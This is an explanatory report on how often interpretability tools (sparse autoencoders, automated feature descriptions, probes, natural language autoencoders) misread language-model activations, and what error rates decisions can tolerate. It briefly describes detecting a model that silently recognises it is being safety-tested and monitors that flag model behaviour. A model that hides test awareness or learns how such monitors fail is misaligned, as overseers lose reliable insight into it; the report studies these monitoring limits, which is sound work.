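# How many errors an interpretability tool can make and still be reliable

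## What counts as a misreading, and what makes an error rate tolerable?

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, produces text by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers that people can't understand just by looking at them. Researchers build tools that translate these numbers into a label, a score or a few sentences. All of these tools are sometimes wrong, and how much that matters depends on the kind of mistake, how mistakes are counted, and how people use the tool's output.

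### The tools and their output

A language model reads and writes text in tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word may take several. The tools below can work on one token at a time, so a page of text can yield hundreds of readings.

For each token, every layer of the model computes an activation, a vector of numbers that encodes information about the text so far. An activation can encode more than its own token. For example, at the line break between two rhyming lines, it may already encode the word that will end the second line.

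A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that splits an activation into parts. It rewrites the activation x as a sum,

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

in which b is a constant vector, each d is a direction from a large learned dictionary, and each f(x) is the strength of that direction in the activation. Nearly all of the strengths are zero. Each unit of the dictionary is a latent, and a latent fires on a token when its strength there is above zero. In May 2024 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, applied the method to one of its commercial models, Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 fired on an average token.

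Latents don't come with names, so a language model is usually given passages on which a latent fires and writes a short feature description. The model then uses the description to predict which other passages will make the latent fire. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) includes this procedure in its benchmark of SAEs. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet has the description "Golden Gate Bridge" and fires most strongly on mentions of the bridge. It also fires more weakly on passages about similar bridges and other monuments, and a user who takes every firing as a mention of the Golden Gate will misread those passages.

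A probe is a small classifier trained on activations, using examples with known answers, to detect one property. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A threshold turns the score into a flag. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, trained linear probes to warn that a model is about to enter a repetition loop, in which it repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. If a probe gave a score of 0.97 to a token shortly before the loop, the resulting flag would be useful. The same flag inside a healthy numbered list or a block of code, where repetition is normal, would be a misreading.

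A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models. One describes an activation in words, the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and used an NLA to describe the activation on the line break after it. The description pointed to a coming rhyme on "rabbit". When the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description and pushed the model's activation in the corresponding direction, the rhyme changed as intended about half the time, which is fair evidence that the description had captured something real. But the descriptions also referred to an earlier line,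 "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", that does not exist. Researchers call such a false statement a confabulation.

### Five measures from one table

In a made-up example, suppose a probe is run on 100 tokens, and a person has checked each one for the property the probe is meant to detect.

| | Property present | Property absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe flags the token | 8 | 4 | 12 |
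| Probe does not flag it | 2 | 86 | 88 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Four measures come straight from the table:

- The base rate is the share of all tokens that have the property: 10 of 100, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 8 of 12, or 67%.
- Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of true cases that the probe flags: 8 of 10, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that the probe wrongly flags: 4 of 90, or 4.4%.

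The probe is wrong on 6 tokens in 100, but a user who acts on its flags is wrong one time in three, and a user who relies on the absence of a flag is wrong on 2 tokens of 88. A probe that never flagged anything would be wrong on only 10 tokens in 100. De Negri and colleagues encountered this problem with repetition loops. Only a few percent of responses contain one, so a monitor that never raises an alarm has high accuracy. For a given recall and false positive rate, precision falls as the property becomes rarer.

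Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" to mean that the concept is reliably present whenever the latent fires, which this report calls precision. In medical statistics, "specificity" means the share of negative cases that a test correctly reports as negative.

The fifth measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is calculated from the scores behind the flags. It is the chance that a randomly chosen token with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen token without it. The table has 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. If the token with the property scores higher in 855 of them, AUROC is 0.95. A random scorer gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it useful for comparing tools, but it doesn't show how many errors a tool will make at the threshold chosen for use.

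A measured error rate also depends heavily on which false accounts the true one is compared with. In an experiment from *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a scoring model compared a true account of an activation with eight false ones. When the false accounts described other activations, the model scored the true account higher in all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent versions of the true account with one, two or four claims made false, it scored the true account higher in 56% to 64% of comparisons, not far above chance. Quoting only the first result would give a very flattering picture of the scoring model.

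Scores computed over whole responses also don't show whether a probe fires early enough to be useful. De Negri and colleagues compared three probes with a crude rule that fires on the last token of any response that hits the length limit. The four had indistinguishable AUROCs over whole responses, even though the crude rule always fires too late to warn of anything. The probes also differed from one another, with one flagging more than three times as many of the tokens just before a loop as either of the other two.

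### The unit of an error

An error rate depends on its denominator, and the same mistakes can often be counted against more than one. A study by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is an example. They tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognises a safety test without mentioning it. From each transcript they picked 50 random tokens of the model's responses, obtained an NLA description for each, and had a grader check whether the description referred to a test. They counted a transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions did.

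For comparison, they ran the procedure on 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, and it flagged two. Suppose both flags are errors and each came from a single description. Every description has four or five snippets, and each snippet makes at least one claim.

| Unit | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | at least 10,000 | 2 | 0.02% or less |
| Token | 2,500 | 2 | 0.08% |
| Transcript | 50 | 2 | 4% |

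The rate grows at least two-hundredfold from the first row to the last, though the tool hasn't changed. Errors can also be counted over a larger unit, the decision about the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treated the 4% as an approximate noise floor and looked for evaluations that rose above it. The flagged share exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and they concluded that NLAs can detect when a model is aware of a test but never says so. That conclusion counts as one decision, and two stray flags among the coding transcripts did not overturn it.

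With SAEs, errors can also be counted per feature. If a feature fires on 300 tokens of a corpus and its description is wrong, that is one error when counting by feature but up to 300 when counting by token. We therefore can't infer the share of correct token readings from a report that 90% of feature descriptions are correct, because the wrong descriptions may belong to features that fire often or to ones that rarely fire.

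The claim row in the table covers only mistakes about whether the model takes its situation to be a test. The same descriptions contain other false statements, at a rate Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call "substantial". For example, an NLA correctly identified the theme of a passage on Korean historical records but named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage does not mention. A grader that looks only for mentions of testing will miss such an error, but the error will mislead an investigator who needs to know which document a model is considering. Much of the research on NLAs counts errors at this level of detail. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, measure the percentage of an NLA's claims about the text that are accurate, and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also ties faithfulness to individual claims.

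It is debatable whether the two coding transcripts were errors. Both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations, so a description that mentions evaluations is true of the text. It becomes false only if someone reads it as evidence that the model thought it was being tested. A misreading is an output that is false of the activation, feature or text it describes, so anyone who counts misreadings has to decide which of these the output is about. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text, but they have no such check for claims about what a model has in mind. The confabulation figures from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cover only claims about the text.

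### False alarms, misses and wrong labels

A false alarm, in which a tool reports something that is absent, lowers the tool's precision. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's own scoring rates the median text on which the Golden Gate Bridge latent fires as irrelevant to the bridge. One possible remedy, raised in the discussion under the post, is to ignore any firing below about half of the latent's maximum strength. The remaining firings would fit the description much better, but the tool would miss genuine mentions of the bridge that activate the latent only weakly.

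Such a loss is a miss, a failure to report what is present, and it lowers recall. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply a strict test, counting a latent as dropped out when it fires on a text but not on a paraphrase with the same meaning. They caution that some latents may encode a particular wording and should switch off when a paraphrase changes it. Misses can also be selective. Karvonen and colleagues describe a latent for words beginning with S that might fire on 95% of them but fail on an arbitrary 5% that other latents have taken over, an effect known as feature absorption.

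The remaining kind of error is in the label. A latent may fire consistently on one thing while its description names another. For example, a latent might fire on every mention of watermelon and nothing else, but be described as "fruit". Someone who trusts that description would think the latent misses apples, pears and plums, when the description is actually too broad.

A miss and a wrong label look the same from outside, because in both cases the latent does not fire on text that fits its description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated them by leaving the description out. They gave a language model 15 passages on which a latent fires, had it write ten similar passages, and counted how many made the latent fire. A bad description could no longer explain a failure to fire, but a bad passage still could, so they asked people to judge 62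 of the passages that had failed. The judges called 79% of these indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the new passages that did make the latent fire, so most of the failures were genuine misses. The paper also contains evidence of wrong labels. In early trials, adding an automated description to the prompt made the new passages less likely to make the latent fire, which Tian and colleagues attributed to descriptions that are sometimes too general and imprecise.

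Written readings can go wrong in a similar way. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence may contain enough information to identify an activation and still explain it wrongly, because training rewards rebuilding the activation accurately and never checks the explanation. The experiment with rival accounts fits their argument, because the true account of an activation was easy to tell from accounts of other activations but hard to tell from a partly false account of the same one.

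These errors need different fixes. Raising a threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. Neither corrects a wrong label, which requires writing a new description or dropping the latent. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) drop latents whose descriptions predict poorly. They test how well each description predicts how strongly its latent fires on 50 documents, measured as a correlation between −1 and 1. In their stricter setting, they keep only latents that score above 0.7.

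### Tolerance belongs to the decision

The tolerance for errors is the highest error rate at which a decision that relies on the tool still meets its stated aim. The tolerance therefore depends on the decision, so before setting it, someone has to say what the decision is for and which mistakes would defeat that aim.

De Negri and colleagues use a similar idea, the error budget, which is the highest rate of one kind of error that a monitor may make. Whoever deploys the monitor chooses the kind of error and the rate. For repetition loops, they cap the share of healthy responses that raise an alarm, and they publish thresholds for caps of 1%, 5% and 10%. For harmful content, where a miss can do more harm than a false alarm, they suggest that the deployer could cap misses instead.

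In some cases the tolerance follows from simple arithmetic. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, inserted a note of low confidence into the working of four language models as they solved mathematics problems. Placed at a mistaken step, the note raised the share of solutions that the model went on to correct by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points, compared with a note of high confidence. Placed at a correct step, it lowered the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points. A monitor that chose where to place the note would help only if it was right often enough. If a correct flag rescues G solutions in 100 and a wrong flag spoils L, the monitor breaks even at

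precision = L / (G + L).

If we again use invented values, with G = 20 and L = 5, the break-even precision is 20%, so the monitor does more good than harm even if nearly four in five of its flags are wrong. With G = 5 and L = 20, the break-even precision is 80%. The probe in the table of 100 tokens has a precision of 67%, so it would do more good than harm in the first case and more harm than good in the second.

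People rely on interpretability tools for three main purposes, each with its own kind of decision:

- In auditing, an investigator reads activations for leads and then tests the leads by other means, as when NLA descriptions of an early Claude Opus 4.6 that answered an English prompt in Russian led Anthropic's researchers to malformed training data.
- In monitoring, the tool runs while a model is generating text, and a flag triggers an action such as stopping the response or sampling a new one.
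- In training, the tool's readings become part of the reward that shapes a model, a use for which researchers have already built reward models out of SAE latents, as Dugan and colleagues note.

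## How often are automated feature descriptions wrong?

A user who acts on an SAE latent relies on its description. Language models write and grade these descriptions, and people have checked very few of them.

The two most direct checks so far, both rough, suggest that about half of the descriptions are good. The faulty descriptions in one check were too broad, while most of the problems in the other were with the latents themselves, which fired on texts with nothing obvious in common.

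### The pipeline, step by step

In 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the method in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, using GPT-4 to describe single neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. The descriptions predicted the neurons' behaviour poorly, partly because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, recomputed the scores of 400 of those neurons and got an average correlation of 0.160, where 1 would be perfect. Researchers soon applied the method to SAE latents, which are usually easier to describe.

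Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, made the method cheap enough to run on whole dictionaries, at an estimated $200 for a million descriptions. Their pipeline has three steps:

1. Run the model on a large body of text, in their case 10 million tokens, and record where each latent fires.
2. Pick excerpts in which the latent fires, mark the tokens responsible, and ask a language model (the explainer) what the excerpts have in common. Their explainer saw 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each.
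3. Give the description to a language model acting as the scorer, along with new excerpts, and see how well it predicts where the latent fires. They used 100 excerpts in which the latent fired and 100 in which it did not.

Errors can enter at each step. In the first, some latents rarely or never fire. In an SAE with 131,000 latents, about 15% never fired in the 10 million tokens, so the explainer had no activating examples to work from.

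In the second step, an explainer given only the excerpts on which the latent fires most strongly tends to write a specific description that fits those excerpts but misses weaker firings. If the excerpts come from the whole range of strengths, the description covers more cases but can become too vague to be useful. Newer pipelines, including the one Dugan and colleagues built for their text detectors, generally sample from the whole range.

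### What each score rewards

Three scores are common in the third step. EleutherAI, the research group behind the pipeline, illustrated their weaknesses in *Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024). Its example is a latent that fires on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose the explainer leaves out the condition and writes "the word *stop*".

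| Score | The scorer's task | How a faulty description can still do well |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict how strongly the latent fires on each token; the score is the correlation with the true strengths | "The word *stop*" covers every firing, and few test excerpts contain "stop" in another context |
| Detection | Say whether the latent fires anywhere in an excerpt | The right general topic can be enough, even if the description names the wrong word |
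| Fuzzing | Say whether the marked tokens are ones on which the latent fires | The right word can be enough, even if the description omits the context |

Researchers often report detection and fuzzing results as balanced accuracy, which averages the share of true cases the scorer accepts and the share of false cases it rejects. Random guessing scores 50%. In EleutherAI's early work, descriptions scored 76% on average, but accuracy could fall below 40% where a latent fired only weakly.

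These scores agree only loosely with human judgement. When Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted the text, the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. A stronger scoring model may agree with people more closely. *C²R* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini matched human judges 97.3% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.74, which could mean most of the cases were easy.

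The test items can also reveal the answer without the description. Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts descriptions of latents. The excerpts in which a latent fired were 17 tokens long and cut so that the strongest firing usually fell on the ninth token, so that token was nearly always marked in the true cases and hardly ever in the false ones. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked, without using the description, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models that read the descriptions averaged 0.838.

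Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the site's code. If the marks in the false cases had been in random places, the rule would have scored 0.880 and would not clearly have beaten the language models. But a second rule, which only counts the marks and ignores their positions, scored 0.969. Chen found little sign that the scorers had used the shortcut, and could not show that it changed which latents ranked highest. Still, a fuzzing score of 0.84 on such items is weak evidence that a description is right, because a scorer could reach that score without a correct description.

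Chen addresses this by repeating the test with descriptions swapped between latents. On excerpts cut at random points, one scorer's simulation scores averaged 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with the swapped ones. The descriptions therefore carry information about when latents fire, although a score of 0.331 shows they are far from complete.

### Why descriptions tend to be too broad

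A description that is too broad, such as "fruit" for a latent that fires only on watermelon, predicts firing with high recall but low precision. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) identify excessive breadth as a general weakness of automated descriptions, and Dugan and colleagues list it among the limitations of their own descriptions.

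Dugan and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears in the dataset without "Hello" before it, the explainer will probably write "the word *Tom*". That description will predict every firing in the dataset and get a perfect score. The mistake will appear only when someone uses the latent on text where "Tom" occurs without "Hello" before it.

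The same thing can happen when the dataset does contain counterexamples, because a random test will rarely include them. Suppose that 1,000 excerpts in a corpus of a million contain "Tom", and that the latent fires only on the 100 of those with "Hello" before it. As a predictor, "the word *Tom*" has a recall of 100% but a precision of 10% on the full corpus. Only 900 of the 999,900 excerpts on which the latent is silent contain "Tom", so if the test draws 50 of them at random, there is about a 96% chance that none contains "Tom" and the description gets a perfect score.

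Dugan and colleagues asked language models to turn some of their descriptions of latents into regular expressions, which are search patterns that a computer can match exactly. They compared where each pattern matched with where the latent fired, using F1, which combines precision and recall and is 100 for a perfect match. Roughly half of the descriptions scored 99.5 or more, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

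This is one of the few checks that doesn't rely on a language model to rate each excerpt, but the researchers call it informal and don't say how many latents they tested. Regular expressions also suit descriptions such as "opening square bracket" much better than descriptions of a topic or tone. Latents in an AI text detector often respond to single words and punctuation marks, so the proportion of near-perfect descriptions could well be lower elsewhere.

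Another way to expose a broad description is to write new text from it and see whether the latent fires. EleutherAI tried this in 2024 and found that a significant fraction of descriptions produced no text that worked. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia:

- The site described one latent as responding to web development instructions. It actually responds to Dart, a particular programming language.
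- It described another as responding to third-person singular verbs. The real trigger is the word "Hates" in film titles.

In both cases, text written from the site's description did not make the latent fire. The paper treats the second description as a fabrication, but "hates" is a third-person singular verb, so the description is arguably another that is far too broad. Two examples chosen to promote a rival explainer can show how far off a plausible label can be, but not how common such errors are.

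Researchers have responded by making the test harder. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi look for sentences that closely resemble the true cases but don't activate the latent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses excerpts that activate a similar latent but not the one being described, and has two language models test each other's descriptions. *SAGE* (2025) uses an agent that proposes several descriptions instead of one, tests each on the SAE and revises them. In the "Hello Tom" example, any of these methods would help only if it produced a sentence containing "Tom" without "Hello" before it.

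### Where the pipeline fails

A low score can mean either that the explainer missed a pattern or that there was no pattern to find. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool for telling these cases apart and tests it on all 16,384 latents of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

Each latent came with 20 excerpts and three descriptions by different language models, and each description had three scores. Three interpretability researchers separately reviewed a selection of latents for about two hours each. They first looked for pairs of latents that split one concept arbitrarily, then judged whether the descriptions fit the excerpts, and finally assigned causes to the remaining failures. A classifier trained on each expert's decisions then labeled the rest of the dictionary.

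| Verdict | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 51% | 46% | 45% |
| No coherent pattern in the excerpts | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| Descriptions missed a topic or other context | 4% | 1% | 4% |
| Descriptions missed a pattern in the wording | under 1% | 7% | 5% |
| Two latents split one concept arbitrarily | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

By these figures, over 80% of the failures come from the SAE, and a better explainer would not fix them. Kim and colleagues conclude that retraining the SAE would help more than rewriting the explainer's instructions.

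The percentages are less reliable than they look. Each expert gave a final verdict on only 85 to 106 latents by hand, and the classifier supplied verdicts for the other 16,000 or so. Kim and colleagues compared both sets of verdicts with a reference set of 233 latents, which one of them had labelled with help from a language model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the experts' own verdicts scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. The reference set was weighted towards difficult cases, which probably makes the classifier look worse than it was.

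In the hand labels alone, 47% to 58% of latents were well explained, which is close to the full result, but only 18% to 24% had no coherent pattern. These aren't better estimates, because the experts did not see a random sample, but they suggest that the finding about good descriptions is more reliable than the one about latents without a pattern. Such latents still outnumbered the explainers' failures by at least two to one in every expert's hand labels.

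Some latents that look incoherent may also have a function that the excerpts don't reveal. Paulo and colleagues describe one that makes a model produce words about reputation, although no simple description fits the texts on which it fires. An expert who sees only the excerpts could easily mistake such a latent for noise. Kim and colleagues accept that such latents may need their own category.

Kim and colleagues also sorted the latents by score alone, without the experts, using the tool's default thresholds. Of the latents with no coherent pattern, 58% passed as well explained, while the experts had correctly identified 67% to 87%. The default pass mark was an average score of 0.35, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so a stricter mark might have let fewer through.

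### One description, many latents

A description can be accurate and still fail to identify its latent, because it may fit others just as well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, measured how often this happens in a public collection of 722 latents from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. It has only 235 different descriptions, and 82.1% of the latents share theirs with at least one other. "Plural nouns" alone describes 101 latents. A latent's description alone narrows it down, on average, to the equivalent of about seven equally likely candidates.

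The usual scores can't detect this. If "plural nouns" accurately predicts when one latent fires, it will probably do so for many of the other 100, and each of those will get a high score. Yet according to the annotators' notes, one fires in algebra, another in scientific writing, and another mainly on the objects of prepositions.

The 82.1% figure probably doesn't apply to a typical dictionary. The 15 most common descriptions in the collection all concern grammatical number or gender, so the latents are much more alike than a random sample would be. People wrote the descriptions, usually in three words or fewer. McCann expects language models to repeat themselves even more, but did not test this. Automated descriptions are often longer, which would make exact repeats less common, though two differently worded descriptions can still be equally true of the same latents. Some repetition is harmless,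 since a model may represent one concept in several layers.

To fix this, McCann proposes a score that compares each latent with its closest neighbours. The scorer gets one text on which only the latent fires and another on which only the neighbour fires, and must pick the one that matches the description. The description "plural nouns" would score about 0.5, the same as guessing, if the neighbour also fired on plural nouns. The method would need roughly 32 times as many calls to the scorer as ordinary detection, and McCann has not yet run it.

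How much it matters that latents share a label depends on how the descriptions are used. A detector that looks for any mention of plural nouns works just as well if 101 latents share that label. But if an auditor reports that a model relies on "the plural nouns feature", another auditor who tries to repeat the work may pick a different one of the 101.

### How many latents must a description get right?

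Few experiments directly measure how many wrong descriptions can be tolerated. In a follow-up to its early work, EleutherAI asked whether descriptions are good enough to replace the SAE itself. A language model would read the descriptions and predict which latents should be active on a token, and its predictions would be fed back into the original model. If the descriptions are good enough, the original model should behave much as before. The tolerance is the number of mistakes that can be fed back before the original model's own predictions get worse.

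The researchers first removed latents without using the descriptions. They ran Gemma 2 9B on 100 sequences of 64 tokens and replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction. Then they rebuilt the activations from only some of the active latents. They compared the result with the model using the full reconstruction, which already performs noticeably worse than the original model.

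The results depended on which latents the researchers kept. When they kept only the strongest 20% of active latents, the disturbance to the model's predictions was of the same order as when they kept all of them. When they chose latents at random, they had to keep most of them to get a similar result. A tool can therefore miss many more latents if the missed ones are weak than if they are random.

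They then tested the descriptions using Llama 3.1 8B as a scorer. Its task was to identify which latents were active on the last token of a 32-token sequence, given descriptions of all the active latents and 1,000 inactive ones. It identified 42% of the active latents, and the 70B version identified 44%. Strongly active latents matter most and were easier to identify, so the text could remain coherent even at this recall. But when the scorer missed some of the strongest latents, the model's predictions could change completely.

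False alarms were the harder problem. The scorer correctly rejected about 90% of inactive latents, but this SAE has 131,000 latents and only about 50 are active on a given token. At that rate, the scorer would wrongly flag about 13,000 latents per token. The table shows the consequences if recall stays at 42%.

| Inactive latents correctly rejected | Wrongly called active | Correctly called active | Precision |
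|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 13,100 | 21 | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | about 131 | 21 | 14% |
| 99.99% | about 13 | 21 | 62% |

EleutherAI puts the required specificity at 99.9% to 99.99%, which allows a false alarm rate between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. The descriptions' rate was at least a hundred times higher. Even when the researchers raised the threshold until only about 50 latents remained, usually none of them were truly active. The scorer was also poor at predicting how strongly a latent fires, with correlations of about 0.2 at best.

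Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and a current scorer would probably do better, but the small gain from a much larger Llama suggests that the descriptions were also part of the problem. This use is also very demanding, because it needs a correct verdict on every latent at every token. An auditor who looks at a handful of latents needs far fewer correct descriptions, although searching a whole dictionary by label partly brings back the problem, because an error in any description can affect the results.

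### What a high score allows a user to conclude

A high score is good evidence that a description predicts firing better than chance on text like the test text, if the test items don't reveal the answer. Scores also help in choosing between descriptions. In EleutherAI's experiment, giving the scorer each description's fuzzing score raised the share of active latents it found from 42% to 58%, a bigger gain than using the larger model gave.

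Dugan and colleagues found a similar benefit from keeping only latents with a description score above 0.7. They asked a language model to rewrite documents to remove one described property at a time, then checked whether their detector's output changed as much as the corresponding latent's importance implied. The match was better with the filter in all six of their comparisons. In one set of peer reviews, the rank correlation rose from 0.69 to 0.80.

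A high score is much weaker evidence about what a latent does inside the model. According to Paulo and colleagues, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) found that scores did not reliably capture how well a description predicts the effect of changing a neuron. Paulo and colleagues compared how well descriptions predicted firing and effects for SAE latents and found a slight negative relationship, so the latents whose firing was easiest to predict were, if anything, a little harder to explain by their effects. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why latents that researchers pick out as "reasoning" features may respond mainly to surface cues that accompany reasoning.

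A high average score also does not show that an SAE has learned the model's own concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), random baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Scores from different studies are hard to compare because, as *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found, the pipeline's settings affect scores more than the SAE's design does.

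Suppose an auditor finds that a latent labelled "deception", with a score of 0.9, fires on a model's reply. That is a reason to read the reply, but the auditor would need to check how the latent behaves on similar text that isn't deceptive before counting the firing as evidence of deception. Such text includes fiction about liars, honest discussion of fraud and polite refusals, which a random test is unlikely to have included.

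## Why do features miss cases they appear to cover?

A latent's failure to fire is good evidence that a concept is absent only if the latent has high recall, and some latents with excellent descriptions have poor recall. An auditor may overlook these misses because a firing latent points to text that can be checked against the description, while nothing draws attention to text where the latent does not fire.

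The best-understood cause is that SAE training penalises latents for firing. When one concept always comes with another, leaving one of their two latents off often gives the lowest training loss.

### One concept, several latents

Spelling is a good test of recall because there is no dispute about which words begin with a given letter. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used it to study Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded the activation on the word itself. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on those activations to detect words that begin with it, then looked for latents that did the same.

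In one SAE, latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l", and latent 7657 fires on tokens that start with a capital "L". This is feature splitting, in which several latents each cover part of one concept. It becomes more common as dictionaries grow.

To detect splits, Chanin and colleagues used a k-sparse probe, which uses only k latents. They first trained a probe on all the latents with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, then trained an ordinary probe on only the k latents with the largest weights. If going from k latents to k + 1 raised F1 by more than 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1, they counted the extra latent as another piece of the same concept. Adding a second latent raises F1 sharply for L but barely changes it for N. They chose 0.03 after seeing that clear splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.1, and later work such as *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same cut-off.

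A user who takes latent 7657 for "the L latent" will miss every lower-case word, but the gap follows an obvious rule, and the user can close it by reading both latents. Splitting is more of a nuisance when it produces many latents. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, give the example of punctuation, which might split into latents for commas, periods and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. The user then has to find all of them, but each one still matches its label.

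Feature absorption does more harm because the main latent looks complete. It fires on almost everything its description covers, and a user couldn't predict the exceptions from the description.

### Why the sparsity penalty creates gaps

A basic SAE learns by minimising both the error in the rebuilt activation and a penalty equal to the total strength of the latents that fire. The penalty keeps most latents inactive.

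The word "short" always starts with S, so the concept "starts with S" is the parent and "short" is its child. If each concept has its own latent and both fire at strength 1 on the word "short", the penalty is 2. The SAE can reduce the penalty to 1 by adding the "starts with S" direction to the direction of the "short" latent. The "short" latent then reconstructs both concepts by itself, so the "starts with S" latent doesn't need to fire on that word. The reconstructed activation is the same in both cases.

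Chanin and colleagues prove that this works by degrees. Let p and c be the directions of the parent and the child, at right angles and of length 1, and let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). On a token with both concepts, the parent's latent fires at 1 − δ and the child's latent at 1. The child's latent has the direction c + δp, so the sum is

(1 − δ)·p + 1·(c + δp) = p + c,

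which is correct for every value of δ. The average penalty is

P(both) × (2 − δ) + P(parent alone),

and it falls steadily as δ rises. As long as the child ever occurs, full absorption is the cheapest option.

The proof allows the child's direction to grow longer as it absorbs the parent. Many SAEs fix every direction at length 1, so the child's latent has to fire at √2, or about 1.41, to rebuild both concepts. This still gives a lower sparsity penalty than the total of 2 from having the parent and child latents each fire at 1.

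Chanin and colleagues also checked the argument by training a small SAE on artificial data. They made up four features with directions at right angles in a space of 50 dimensions. Feature 0 was present in 25% of activations and each of the other three in 5%. When the four occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them perfectly. The researchers then changed one thing, allowing feature 1 to occur only together with feature 0, still in 5% of activations. The formula gives the following penalties for the pair:

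| | Feature 0 alone (20% of activations) | Features 0 and 1 (5% of activations) | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption | 1 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Full absorption | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The SAE learned the solution with a penalty one sixth lower. In that solution, the latent for feature 0 did not fire whenever feature 1 was present, while the latents for features 2 and 3 were unaffected. The latent for feature 0 has perfect precision, but its recall is only 80%, because feature 0 occurs in 25% of all activations and the latent fires in only 20%.

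In a real model the strength of a concept varies, so a latent can fire weakly on a case it should cover instead of missing it entirely. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of feature 0 vary, its latent fired at 1.00 when the feature occurred alone at full strength, but at only 0.22 when feature 1 was also present. If feature 0 weakened to 0.75 alongside feature 1, the latent did not fire. They call this partial absorption, and they also found it when feature 1 occurred without feature 0 in 5% of cases. Raising the threshold, the remedy suggested for the Golden Gate Bridge latent, would turn these weak firings into misses.

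### The latent that is silent on "short"

The example of "short" comes from a real SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. Its latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S and has an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and the linear probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085 fires instead, and it responds only to variants of that word, such as "short" and "SHORT".

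This alone doesn't show absorption, because the model might not be using either latent to spell the word. Chanin and colleagues therefore ablated the latents one at a time, setting each to zero and measuring how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct letter over the other 25. For "short", removing latent 1085 had a far larger effect than removing any other latent.

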